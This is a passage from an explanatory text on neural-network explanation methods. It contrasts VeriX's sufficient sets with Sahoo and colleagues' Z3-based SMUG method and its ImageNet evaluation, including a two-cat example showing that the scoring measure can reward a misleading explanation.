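The VeriX paper points out that corrections and sufficient sets are closely related. Suppose changing three features together can flip a label but changing any two of them cannot. Then fixing one of the three and every feature outside the group gives a sufficient set. This set is usually far from minimal because it contains all but two features.

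### Using gradients to shrink the solver's problem

Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Symbolic Methods using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation*, first tried to explain a whole network with Z3, the solver that DeepCheck uses. They tried to find the smallest set of pixels that preserves the label when all the others are set to black. The network had only one hidden layer of 32 units, yet Z3 solved the problem for only 41 of 100 MNIST images according to the main text, or 34 according to the appendix, which gives a one-hour time limit.

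This definition is weaker than VeriX's because it tests only one value of each hidden pixel. In the two-input network, keeping x1 at 0.6 and setting x2 to 0 leaves the label at A, so x1 appears sufficient and x2 again gets no credit.

Their practical method, SMUG, gives the solver only the first layer of the network:

1. Use integrated gradients to score the first layer's neurons, and select those that most support the label (3,000 for an ImageNet photograph).
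2. Have Z3 find the smallest set of pixels that keeps all the selected neurons on when the other pixels are black.
3. Score each of these pixels by adding up the scores of the selected neurons that it feeds.

The first layer's totals are linear in the pixels, so the solver's conditions stay simple however deep the network is. SMUG also saves time by treating each block of 4 × 4 pixels as one unknown.

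Sahoo and colleagues tested SMUG on 3,304 ImageNet photographs with Inception-v1, a convolutional network. They cropped each photograph to the smallest box around the highlighted pixels, enlarged the crop and ran the network on it. The score is log(area) − log(confidence), where the area is the box's share of the photograph, so lower scores are better. SMUG's median score was −1.26, compared with −0.29 for integrated gradients applied directly to the pixels.

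Highlighting every pixel that feeds the selected neurons, without using the solver, scored −1.23. Nearly all of SMUG's advantage on this measure therefore came from applying integrated gradients to neurons instead of pixels. The solver's contribution was to reduce the highlighted area from 43% of the photograph to 18%.

SMUG does not prove that the highlighted pixels preserve the label, because the solver's conditions leave out every layer after the first. Sahoo and colleagues avoid running the network on the masked image because such images look unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to them may be unreliable. The same concern applies to VeriX when ε is large, because its proofs then cover many images that would never occur in practice, and an explanation may include pixels that matter only for those images.

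The researchers showed that their measure can give a wrong explanation a good score. A brute-force search for the box with the best score reached −2.27, far better than SMUG's score. They then gave the network a picture of a large cat beside a copy a quarter of its size. Removing the small cat lowered the network's confidence only from 0.84 to 0.83, while removing the large one lowered it to 0.15. SMUG and integrated gradients both highlighted the large cat, but the brute-force search chose the small one because it fits in a smaller box.
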